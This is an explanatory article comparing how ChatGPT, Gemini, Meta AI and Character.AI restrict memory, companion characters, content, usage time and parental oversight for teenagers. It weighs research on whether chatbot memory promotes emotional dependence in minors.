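# Age-Tiered Feature Restrictions in Consumer Chatbots and the Case for Them

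## What age tiers are and how a chatbot remembers

A consumer chatbot is a conversational program for the general public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns from a large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Several companies now give minors (people under 18) a different version of their chatbot. This version may not remember earlier conversations, or may let a parent control that memory. It may also refuse romantic roleplay and avoid more subjects than the adult version does.

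These restrictions mostly concern teenagers, which here means people aged 13 to 17; "child" means anyone younger. *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 64% of teenagers in the United States say they have used chatbots, most often to look things up or get help with schoolwork. About 12% have turned to one for emotional support or advice. Much of the worry behind the restrictions is about that smaller group, but the restrictions apply to all teenagers.

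### Tiers, minimum ages and age assurance

An age tier is a version of a chatbot with its own features and rules for users in one age band. One example is ChatGPT for Teens, which adds study tools and break reminders to ChatGPT and removes some kinds of conversation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in this tier if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

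A minimum age, by contrast, bars younger users from the whole product. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* sets the age for Claude at 18, so a 16-year-old cannot use even a reduced version. The two policies need different defences because a minimum age removes homework help along with the risks, whereas a tier removes only particular features, and we can ask whether removing each one does any good.

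A service can have both a minimum age and age tiers. In December 2024, CBS News reported that Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented or imitated characters, required users to be at least 13, ran a separate, more conservative model for teenagers, and relied on users to report their own age. The two policies can also be hard to tell apart. Character.AI later closed open-ended chat to under-18s but planned to let them make videos and stories. This kept a tier in name but effectively set a minimum age for the service's central feature.

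The Global Online Safety Regulators Network's *Position Statement Age Assurance and Online Safety Regulation* (2026) uses "age assurance" for any approach that estimates, infers or verifies someone's age. Services can use it to apply tiers or minimum ages. *Age assurance for the Children's code*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes it as a way to tailor a service to children or restrict their access. A tier reaches the right people only to the extent that its age assurance works. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age, so some adults will get the teenage product.

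### How memory works

The language model inside a chatbot keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they stay fixed while people use it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three things called memory. The weights hold a compressed, imperfect trace of the training text. The context is the text in front of the model for the current reply. External memory consists of logs, profiles and documents that the company stores outside the model. The product's software copies selected pieces of these into the context. When people say that a chatbot remembers them from last week, they are talking about external memory.

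Companies may also train later models on users' chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the company may do so on personal accounts when the user has left the relevant setting on. This training changes the weights of a future model, but it is not how ChatGPT recalls details from a user's earlier chats, such as a sister's name.

Even within a single chat, a chatbot keeps track of the conversation because the software resends the earlier messages to the model, followed by the new one, each time the user writes. The model produces its reply from the whole text. This works as long as the conversation fits inside the context window, the limit on how much text the model can take in at once.

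Persistent memory is information about a user that a chatbot keeps after one conversation and uses in later ones. It extends the same method across chats. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests for chatbots with long-term memory, write the simplest arrangement as a formula. Let M be the stored statements about a user and q the user's new question. The software then builds a prompt

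p = [M ∥ q]

where the sign ∥ means joining one piece of text to another. The model generates its answer from p. In practice M often appears as a list of bullet points in the system prompt, the block of instructions that the company places ahead of the user's words. Remembered facts therefore reach the model as ordinary text. No separate channel marks them as private, or as irrelevant to the question at hand.

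Products differ more in how they fill M. ChatGPT has used two methods, which OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes:

- Saved memories, which arrived in April 2024, are short notes. The system wrote them during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip.
- Since April 2025 a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, has gone through past chats and drawn out what seems useful without anyone asking. The 2026 version also revises what it holds, so that a note about going to Singapore in July becomes, in August, a note about having been there.

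The software can also search stored material for passages relevant to the new message and insert only those. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, describes such retrieval as the typical way to bring external memory into the current context. It also warns that long-term memory is prone to overload and stale content.

Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* says that Gemini's memory of past chats is on by default in the UK, and that users can import memories from rival chatbots. ChatGPT can draw on old conversations, files and connected email, depending on the plan and region.

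Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that her friend Jess has read her private messages aloud to other girls, and that she and Jess have stopped speaking. The software stores a line such as "Has fallen out with her friend Jess, who shared her private messages." On Thursday the girl opens a new chat and says she doesn't want to go to school the next day.

With memory on, the model receives the company's instructions, the sentence about Jess and the girl's new message, so it will probably reply with a question about whether the problem has to do with Jess. With memory off, the same model receives the same text without the sentence about Jess. It may reply with a question about what is wrong, or list common reasons for dreading school.

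She can supply that sentence herself by explaining the quarrel again. She can also reopen Monday's chat and continue it, which puts its text back into the context. Switching memory off therefore removes unprompted recall, but users can still restore much of the continuity themselves.

Turning memory off in ChatGPT does not erase old chats. They stay in the history, and if someone turns memory on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from them. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. OpenAI also makes limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations, whatever the memory setting. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent can manage the memory controls. Suppose a girl tells ChatGPT about a quarrel on Monday and her parent turns memory off on Wednesday. That would change Thursday's reply, but her account of the quarrel would still be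 in her list of chats.

### Companion modes, relational style and content filters

A companion mode is a feature or product, such as Replika or Character.AI, that presents the chatbot as a friend, partner or character with whom the user has a continuing relationship. People also seek company from chatbots that are not presented this way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third of 2,028 UK adults, surveyed before an experiment, had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a dedicated companion product. A rule that covers only companion apps would miss most of this use, at least among adults.

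Relational style is wording that signals warmth, feelings or commitment, such as "I am here for you". Kirk and colleagues include in it humour, simulated emotion, claims to have lived through things, and the gradual self-disclosure that brings people closer. Under OpenAI's rules for under-18s, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

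A chatbot's style and its memory are separate features, though they are easy to confuse because a good friend has both. On Thursday, the chatbot could still tell the girl that it cares about her deeply with memory off, and it could bring up Jess without any warmth if memory were on. Kirk and colleagues varied the two independently in their experiment, making the model warmer or colder and giving or denying it access to each person's earlier chats. Evidence that a warm style deepens attachment is therefore not evidence about memory, and a company could restrict either one without the other.

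A content filter is a set of rules or software that blocks or softens answers on set subjects. In January 2026, the content OpenAI filtered for accounts it judged to be under 18 included graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, material promoting extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Some filters are separate from the model and check its inputs or outputs. Companies can also train a model to avoid a subject. Lin stresses that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not just a removable layer.

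### Frequent use, attachment and emotional dependence

Researchers measure heavy use of chatbots, fondness for them and dependence on them separately, though writing about teenagers and chatbots often treats the three as stages of one condition. A finding about one may not apply to another.

Frequent use can be measured by time spent. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, recorded how many minutes 981 adults spent with ChatGPT each day over four weeks. The average was a little over five minutes, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. The researchers caution that high use alone cannot explain how people fare, and cite research on video games in which deeply involved players did better than lonely people who played casually.

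Attachment is a felt bond with the chatbot. The concept comes from John Bowlby's work on infants and their caregivers, and psychologists have since applied it to adult couples and to pets. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) gives its usual components as seeking closeness, turning to the other for comfort (a safe haven) and relying on the other as a secure base. Kirk and colleagues' main measure of attachment was the sadness people felt when their conversations ended. Attachment is not harmful in itself, and most people are attached to someone.

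A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for emotional needs, find that reliance hard to reduce, and it displaces other relationships or activities. A teenager who chats every night about algebra is a frequent user. A teenager who feels briefly sad when she closes the app, but then goes out with friends, is attached. A teenager who can't calm down without the chatbot when she's upset, has tried and failed to cut down, and has stopped calling her friends is dependent.

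Questionnaires do not separate these concepts very well, so the wording of a scale's items is a better guide to what it measures than the scale's name. The emotional dependence scale that Fang and colleagues used covers a sense of needing the chatbot and distress at separation from it, which is close to what Kirk and colleagues call attachment. The same study used a separate scale for problematic use, which covers compulsive use with damaging consequences, and another for time with other people. A high "dependence" score there therefore does not show that anyone has given up seeing friends. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which develops a questionnaire on emotional bonds with AI, lists under emotional dependence the statement "I regard this AI as my emotional companion", which someone who is only attached might well accept.

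In everyday use, "dependence" means something different again. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 agreed that they were dependent. Those 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, and the rest several times a week, but session length did not distinguish the groups. When asked whether they were emotionally dependent, both groups gave a median answer at the lowest point on a five-point scale. The dependence they described was mostly habit, saving time, and handing over schoolwork and decisions, though some also relied on chatbots to calm down or sort through their feelings. These were young adults describing themselves, and teenagers may differ. Still, a survey that simply asks young people whether they depend on AI will count many who mean that they use it for schoolwork.

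### How tiers spread, 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT gained memory in April 2024, before it had a separate version for teenagers. Character.AI, a companion service, made an early move towards age tiers. A mother sued the company over her son's death in October 2024, and in December it announced a separate model for teenagers. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) described the model as an attempt to steer teenagers away from sensitive or suggestive content.

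ChatGPT's memory expanded on 10 April 2025, when it began to refer to all of a user's past conversations as well as to saved notes, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. That September, the company announced that it was working on age prediction, which infers a user's age from how they use their account. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) also promised that parents would be able to disable memory on a teenager's account by the end of the month.

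Character.AI went further on 29 October 2025, when it said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). By then, the US Federal Trade Commission was questioning seven companies about chatbots and children, and Meta had announced controls that would let parents block AI characters from early 2026.

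On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) gives teenagers' different developmental needs as the reason. On 20 January 2026, OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction on its consumer plans, with the EU to follow some weeks later. It released ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT. Meta took longer with Instagram, which it bought in 2012. Huamani and Ortutay note that Instagram had no teen accounts until 2024.

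## Which features companies change for younger users

ChatGPT, Meta AI and Character.AI keep minors away from romantic roleplay or companion characters, and Google has added filters meant to stop Gemini from telling minors it is a person. OpenAI leaves ChatGPT's saved memories on for teenagers where the feature is available, unless a parent turns them off, but Google has not made Gemini's saved information feature available to anyone under 18.

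The usual minimum age is 13. Google requires people to be at least 13, or the equivalent age in their country, to use Gemini with a personal or school account, and 18 to use it with a work account. Younger children need a supervised account, and a parent has to turn Gemini on in Family Link, Google's app for parents. Google does not offer this option in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Claude's minimum age is 18, so it has no teenage version.

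Meta AI is the assistant built into Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger, and it is also available as a separate app. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, says users must be at least 13 but notes that Meta AI has no strong age verification. MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026) reports that Meta was extending its age detection system worldwide in November 2026. The system moves people into teen accounts if it judges them to be 13 to 17, even if they signed up as adults.

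| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Meta AI | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 13 | 13; younger with a parent's permission in some countries | 13 | 13 |
| Memory | Saved memories on by default where available; a linked parent can turn them off | No saved information under 18 | Saves details about users; no separate rule for teenagers | Open-ended chat closed to under-18s |
| Other personalisation and ads | Can connect health data unless a parent objects | No Personal Intelligence under 18 | Chats influence content and ads in most regions; unclear for teenagers' ads | – |
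| Companion characters and romantic roleplay | No romantic roleplay or romantic language | Filters against claiming to be a person or playing a harmful character | No AI characters; no romantic or sexual chat | No open-ended chat with characters; videos, stories and streams remain |
| Content filters | Extra safeguards, some of which a parent may be able to turn off | Extra filters for signed-in minors | Standard modelled on films for ages 13 and over; stricter option for parents | Characters with mature themes hidden or removed (2025) |
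| Time limits and breaks | Break reminders; optional quiet hours | Under 13, a parent can turn Gemini off | Parents can set limits and breaks | Two hours a day |
| Parental controls | Optional; either side can unlink | Under 13, a parent must give access | Optional; weekly topics and self-harm alerts | Reports on activity and time spent |

### ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens is available to free and paid personal accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes it as "the same capable ChatGPT" with extra tools and protections, so the company does not present it as a weaker model. OpenAI can move an adult account into the teenage version if its estimate of the user's age changes, and an adult placed there by mistake can verify their age to leave.

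Many of the additions concern schoolwork. If a student seems to be looking for a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT can suggest study mode, which offers hints and questions to help them work out the answer. Teenagers or their parents can also schedule study hours, when new chats start in that mode. OpenAI reported "promising gains in student performance" from its own early evaluation of such tools, but gave no figures in its launch announcement. Gains in learning are also not evidence that the tier protects anyone.

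The August 2026 launch also changed the rules for how ChatGPT talks to teenagers. An existing rule already banned romantic roleplay, such as playing a teenager's boyfriend at her request. OpenAI added rules against using romantic language, encouraging dependence and implying that ChatGPT has feelings. These also cover ordinary conversation, so ChatGPT shouldn't tell a teenager that it missed her over the weekend. The new rules don't restrict memory.

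A tester can check for romantic language by reading a single reply. Encouraging dependence is harder to spot, because a reply that comforts a user on one bad evening might harm her if she got it every night for two months. OpenAI has begun to publish results from tests of how its models treat under-18s. The areas it named at the launch were self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. It did not name emotional dependence, so the announcement includes no measure of whether ChatGPT follows that rule.

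### Memory and other personalisation

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the default for each setting that a parent can manage on a linked teenager's account. The saved memories setting is on by default where the feature is available, though it may start off in some regions. A parent can turn it off, and the teenager can't turn it back on while the accounts are linked. OpenAI describes the setting only in terms of saved memories, so it is unclear whether turning it off also stops the background process that draws on past chats.

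By contrast, Google's Gemini can remember facts and preferences for adults who ask it to, such as that they don't own a car, but the feature "isn't available to users under 18", according to *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. The same age limit applies to Personal Intelligence, a newer feature that Google describes as drawing on past chats, custom instructions and connected Google apps, including Gmail, Google Photos and YouTube. Google also excludes supervised accounts from Personal Intelligence. Children under 13 also can't use Keep Activity, the setting that saves Gemini activity to a Google account.

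If the girl who fell out with Jess used ChatGPT, on Thursday it could by default bring up the quarrel without her mentioning it. Under Google's rule, Gemini would have no saved note about Jess, so the girl would have to explain again what had happened. However, Google has expanded Gemini's memory since it wrote that rule, and the help page still refers to an older settings menu, so the age limit may not cover every newer form of memory.

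Neither company gives a reason for its default on its help page. Google says its limit on saved information applies "for now", and it first offered Personal Intelligence only to paying adults in the US who used Gemini in English. The age limit may therefore reflect a cautious launch as much as a judgement that memory harms teenagers. OpenAI lists memory, along with voice and image generation, among the features that some parents may want to turn off. Leaving memory on by default doesn't show that OpenAI has found it safe, and neither company's default is evidence about dependence.

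ChatGPT also lets eligible teenagers connect health data to a feature called Health. The feature is on by default, but teenagers choose which sources to connect. If a parent turns Health off, OpenAI deletes the synced data but keeps existing chats. Parents cannot see the data or the conversations. This personalisation goes well beyond remembering details such as a friend's name, whereas Google doesn't let teenagers connect even their email to Personal Intelligence.

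Meta AI can remember details about a user, whether or not the user asks it to. It can also use a person's age, gender and interests from their activity on Meta's other products. Meta's explanation of this memory feature includes no separate rule for teenagers and no mention of a parental control, so it is unclear whether all teenagers have the feature. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that assesses technology for families, tested Meta AI and found that its memory brought back details about extreme weight loss and self-harm.

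Meta's rules on advertising leave a similar gap. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and ads in most regions. In an older guide for families, Meta promises that age and location are the only information about a teenager it uses to show them ads. If that promise still holds, a teenager who asks Meta AI about running shoes shouldn't see more ads for them as a result. She might still see more videos about running, because the promise covers only ads.

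### Companion characters and romantic roleplay

Meta at first planned to let parents decide whether teenagers could talk to its AI characters, which are chatbots with their own personas, separate from the Meta AI assistant. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang (2025) announced that parents would be able to block particular characters or turn off one-on-one chats with all of them. At the time, they said, teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies.

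On 23 January 2026, before those controls had arrived, Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to its existing characters worldwide. The pause applied to users who gave a teenage birthday and to those who claimed to be adults but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers. Meta described the pause as temporary and said it was building a new version of the characters that would come with the promised parental controls. Teenagers could still use the assistant.

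The pause does not appear to have ended and has probably lasted most of a year. According to a later Meta help page, teenagers can chat only with Meta AI, not with AI characters, and Meta has removed the links they could use to reach AI Studio, its tool for making characters. Meta's announcements for parents in July and October 2026 were about the assistant, and the company seems not to have announced the characters' return by November.

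Character.AI lets under-18s make videos, stories and streams with its characters but no longer lets them hold open-ended chats, according to *Character.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Before the ban, teenagers could chat with a smaller pool of characters, according to ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*.

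Google's restriction is narrower. Its added filters for minors try to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person, claiming human emotions or playing a harmful character. Google doesn't describe a ban on playing all characters, so a child might still ask Gemini to answer as a pirate. Google also advises parents to explain that Gemini is not a friend and that children should not use it to discuss personal problems or secrets. It warns that the responses can seem "overly encouraging or supportive".

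The UK adults whom Kirk and colleagues surveyed mostly turned to general-purpose systems for company. If teenagers do the same, many could still seek companionship from the assistants that Meta and Google leave open to them, even without access to characters. The rules for an assistant's ordinary conversation would then matter more than the absence of characters.

### Content filters

In its default setting for teenagers, Meta aims to prevent Meta AI from giving responses that would feel out of place in a film rated suitable for ages 13 and over. In this setting, Meta trains the assistant not to have sexual or romantic conversations with teenagers or give them recipes for alcoholic drinks (Meta, 2026). Parents can choose a stricter setting, called Limited Content, in which the assistant declines a broader range of requests.

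The comparison gives parents a familiar reference point, but a chatbot writes a new reply each time, and no rating board reviews it first as one would a finished film. Meta notes that the Motion Picture Association, the American film industry body whose guidelines it drew on, has not endorsed its settings.

Meta's documents also differ on what the assistant does when a teenager mentions suicide. According to its help page for parents, Meta AI "will not engage" on sensitive topics, including suicide, but points to help resources when appropriate. In July 2026, however, Meta said it was improving the assistant so that it acknowledged teenagers' feelings and didn't end the conversation too abruptly. More than 75 clinicians had reviewed its responses to hundreds of prompts, but Meta didn't publish how many they judged appropriate. Such a review can improve the assistant, but without the results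 outsiders can't tell how often it gets these conversations wrong.

ChatGPT's extra safeguards for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's cover much the same subjects as the filters it had in January 2026. They are on by default, and a parent may be able to turn them off. OpenAI says that doing so leaves the other teenage protections in place. But the safeguards cover romantic roleplay, and OpenAI's rules for the model separately forbid romantic language with minors, so it's hard to tell from the documents what a 16-year-old could do after a parent turned the safeguards off.

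Google says that its filters are not perfect and that a child may see content the parent doesn't want them to see. The same caution applies to the other companies' filters. Anyone with a teenage account can check that a company has removed a feature, but checking that a model avoids a subject as trained takes many conversations, including long ones and ones in which the user tries to get round the rule.

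### Time limits and break reminders

Character.AI has the firmest time limit of the four services. The eSafety Commissioner lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, though the limit matters less now that teenagers can't hold open-ended chats.

ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take breaks but does not make them stop. Parents can set quiet hours, which are one or more blocks of time when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. A parent worried about late-night conversations could block 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Quiet hours are off by default, so they apply only to teenagers whose parents turn them on.

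On Meta's apps, supervising parents can schedule breaks and limit total use, including time spent talking to AI, to as little as 15 minutes a day. A legal settlement may soon make some limits the default. Michigan Public (2026) reported in August that Meta had agreed to limit under-18s to two hours and block them between midnight and 6 a.m., restrictions that only a parent could lift. The California Attorney General, one of 51 attorneys general in the coalition, said the settlement still needed court approval. The lawsuit concerned Instagram and Facebook, and it isn't clear whether the limits would also apply to the separate Meta AI app.

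A two-hour limit would affect very few people who use a chatbot as the adults in Fang and colleagues' experiment did, since even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. Teenagers may use companion services for much longer, and the limit on Meta's apps would also count time spent scrolling through posts. For a general-purpose chatbot, a night-time block would probably change how people use it more than a two-hour limit would, because it would stop even a ten-minute conversation at 2 a.m.

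### What parents can see and change

On ChatGPT, parental controls begin when a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, which the other must accept. The parent can then manage settings but cannot read conversations. OpenAI may notify the parent if trained reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating. It may also notify the parent if it permanently closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The notification briefly describes the concern but does not include a transcript.

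Either person can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI tells the parent, but the parent can no longer manage the settings or receive safety notifications. A parent's block on Health ends too, and the teenager could presumably turn memory back on. The built-in protections do not depend on the link, so the account should remain in the teenage tier. The parental off switch for memory is therefore quite weak, because it works only if the teenager agrees to link the accounts and leaves them linked.

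Meta shows parents more about what teenagers discuss. In *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), Meta announced that supervising parents could see the topics their teenager had raised with Meta AI over the past seven days. In October, Meta began adding the same view to the separate Meta AI app (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). Parents see up to ten broad topics but not the messages, and teenagers can see the same list.

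The topics are too broad to reveal much about attachment. In Meta's example, a teenager's question about how to help a friend who is having trouble with his siblings would appear as "Relationships". The girl's quarrel with Jess would probably appear under the same heading. That heading also covers families, couples, self-identity and "interactions with AI", and Meta shows the parent all of these subjects whichever one came up. A parent could therefore see "Relationships" every week without learning whether the teenager was asking for advice about friends or treating the chatbot as a friend. Very short messages may produce no topic at all.

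Since July 2026, Meta has alerted supervising parents in the US, UK, Australia and Canada when a teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Software flags the conversation, and a person reviews it before Meta sends an alert. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent anyway and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026) reported in October that Meta was extending its parental alerts to searches on Facebook.

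Both companies' systems can miss families who need them. OpenAI warns that its notifications may not identify every concern, and neither company can alert a parent who hasn't set up supervision. Meta says that enrollment in supervision among American teenagers more than doubled in a year, but did not say how many were enrolled. Higher enrollment alone doesn't show whether supervision helps. Testing that would require comparing what happens to teenagers with and without it, and accounting for any differences between parents who sign up and those who don't.

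### From 13 to 18

ChatGPT for Teens places everyone from 13 to 17 in one tier. Meta's default setting and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat also apply equally across that age range, and Google's limits on personalisation change at 18. A 13-year-old and a 17-year-old using the same service with the same settings therefore get much the same product. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's appeal to developmental science, since a 13-year-old is often still in middle school and a 17-year-old may be months from university. The companies leave it to parents to adjust some settings as a teenager grows up.

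A few restrictions also depend on local law. Meta stops teenagers in Tennessee and Puerto Rico from sharing, liking, remixing or commenting on "vibes", a type of post in the Meta AI app.

The change at 18 is much larger. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that the company notifies the user, and any linked parent, about a week before it removes the teenage protections. The parental link then ends, along with quiet hours and safety notifications. The user can turn the sensitive content filter back on, but that doesn't restore every protection. They can also relink accounts with a parent by sending or accepting an invitation.

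Other account settings do not change. OpenAI doesn't describe deleting saved memories at this point, so if ChatGPT saved a note about a quarrel when a user was 15, the note would presumably still be available to it when she was 18. By then, the rules for minors against romantic roleplay and against encouraging dependence would no longer apply to her.

The change also depends on OpenAI's record or estimate of the user's age, so it may come too early. If a 16-year-old receives notice that her protections are about to end, she may be able to verify her age through Persona, an outside company, but her parent can't do this for her. A teenager who prefers the adult version could ignore the notice.

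## Why the restrictions are thought to protect minors

Companies explain their restrictions only briefly. OpenAI says its limits on content take account of differences in how teenagers perceive risk, control impulses, respond to peers and regulate their emotions. It doesn't give these reasons for letting parents control the chatbot's memory feature. Fuller arguments come from research on relationships and child development, and from professional bodies such as the American Psychological Association (APA).

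### The argument about memory

Together, this work suggests that persistent memory could lead to emotional dependence in five steps:

1. Being remembered makes a chatbot feel like a partner with whom the user shares a past.
2. People tell more to a partner who feels familiar.
3. Disclosure and continuity build attachment.
4. Attachment turns into dependence more often in minors than in adults, because minors' judgement, impulse control and relationships with peers are still developing.
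5. Removing memory interrupts this process.

The argument depends on all five. For example, if teenagers grow just as attached to a chatbot without memory, turning memory off won't protect them, however vulnerable they are.

Step 1 draws on research into anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human thoughts and feelings in things that aren't human. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites a theory that people with strong social needs are quicker to see a mind in something that responds to them. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, a review of research on early childhood, reports that children often credit voice assistants with intentions. Chatbots also give an impression of continuity between conversations.

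*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) attributes the sense of a relationship with a chatbot to three things: the chatbot answers what the user has just said, it seems to share a past with them, and it seems to be someone. Memory mainly supplies the shared past, so a chatbot without it may still feel like a partner, but memory can strengthen that feeling. One companion user interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) felt more immersed when a character remembered things unprompted: "It feels like he is a real person."

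This step depends on people seeing a chatbot with memory as more of a partner than the same chatbot without it. The experimental evidence so far supports this, at least for adults. Kirk and colleagues found that access to earlier chats made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool (cited in Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*).

### From disclosure to attachment

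Steps 2 and 3 rest on social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. It explains how people become close by telling each other about themselves. Disclosure varies in breadth (the range of topics and the detail and time people give to each) and depth (how personal the information is). *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) describes people as weighing the drawbacks and rewards of disclosure. If someone shares something small and gets sympathy rather than ridicule, sharing something bigger seems safer. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) adds that disclosure and liking reinforce each other.

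Suppose the girl who fell out with Jess tells a chatbot about the quarrel and gets a kind reply. A few days later it asks how things are with Jess, and she admits that she has been eating lunch alone. The following week she says she dreads going to school. Each disclosure is more personal than the last, and she doesn't have to explain the background again because the chatbot remembers their earlier conversations.

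The theory, however, describes two people who both take a risk, and a chatbot risks nothing. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports that people already tell chatbots highly personal things they wouldn't tell another person. If a chatbot feels safe to people from the start, its memory may not lead them to share much more.

A chatbot's memory could make people less willing to confide in it. Psychologists have long noticed that people confide in a stranger on a train because they don't expect to meet again. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, had 127 adults talk to a chatbot that introduced itself either as a companion who would remember them or as a stranger who wouldn't. When the chatbot asked about loneliness in the first of two sessions, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger. When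 it began with hobbies and asked about loneliness the next day, the difference was no longer significant. Memory may therefore discourage new users from confiding but not returning users, and the argument is mainly about returning users.

Step 2 depends on returning users disclosing more to a chatbot with memory than to one without. Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. Adults whose chatbot had memory didn't report more intimate conversations than other participants, and they didn't feel closer to the chatbot.

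Disclosure may result from attachment as well as cause it, since people confide in those they already like. A survey showing that attached teenagers disclose more would therefore not establish step 3. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companions attract strong attachment because they respond, seem to empathise, are always available, validate feelings and don't appear to judge. His list does not include memory, although he says personalisation helps make a companion seem empathetic. A teenager could become attached to a chatbot that is kind and always available, even if it doesn't remember their earlier conversations.

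### Why minors might be more vulnerable

Step 4 gives a reason to treat minors differently, beyond a general worry about chatbots. Mitchell Prinstein, the APA's chief of psychology, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the parts of the brain that respond to social rewards mature rapidly at puberty, while the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and impulse control, doesn't fully mature until the mid-20s (Prinstein, 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). Teenagers therefore can't yet fully regulate their desire for attention and approval, which a chatbot can offer at any hour.

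Prinstein also worries that chatbots deprive teenagers of social practice. Teenagers learn empathy and compromise by working through disagreements, and a chatbot that nearly always agrees with them offers little chance to do so. He describes a possible cycle in which a teenager who finds friendships difficult retreats to a chatbot, gets less practice with people, becomes more likely to face rejection, and retreats again. This cycle could turn attachment into dependence as the chatbot gradually displaces other relationships.

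The cycle depends on what chatbot use replaces. Prinstein says that every hour with a chatbot is an hour in which a teenager isn't developing social skills with other people. That is true, but the chatbot reduces her practice only if she would otherwise have spent some of that hour with them, rather than, for example, watching videos alone in her room.

The evidence on development itself is strong. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined data on 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 who took tests of abilities such as planning, working memory and holding back an automatic response. Performance improved rapidly from age 10 to 15, then more slowly until 18, and reached adult levels between 18 and 20. The gap with adults on these measures is therefore considerable at 13 but slight by 17.

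Self-control in social situations seems to take longer to develop. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* cites a study of 5,404 people in 11 countries which suggests that reasoning reaches adult levels at about 16, while impulse control, thinking about the future and resistance to peer pressure continue developing into the 20s. The two results can both be right, because a laboratory test shows what a teenager can do when she is calm, and she may be upset when she talks to a chatbot after a bad day at school.

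None of these studies measured dependence on chatbots. To test step 4 directly, researchers would have to follow minors and adults who were equally attached to the same chatbot and compare how many in each group lost control of their use or dropped their friends. If the proportions were similar, the case for restricting only minors would be much weaker. Prinstein argues that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act". That is reasonable when teenagers lose little from a restriction, so the case for restrictions also depends on how much they would lose.

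### What turning memory off would do

Even if the first four steps are right, turning memory off might not help. The chatbot would still be warm and always available, and teenagers could still reopen old chats. Their reasons for using it would also remain. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on young people and AI safety, links dependence on companions to loneliness, low mood and unmet emotional needs, and warns that restricting access alone may not address these. Step 5 would be wrong if teenagers whose chatbots had memory turned off were no less dependent some months later than similar teenagers whose chatbots kept it.

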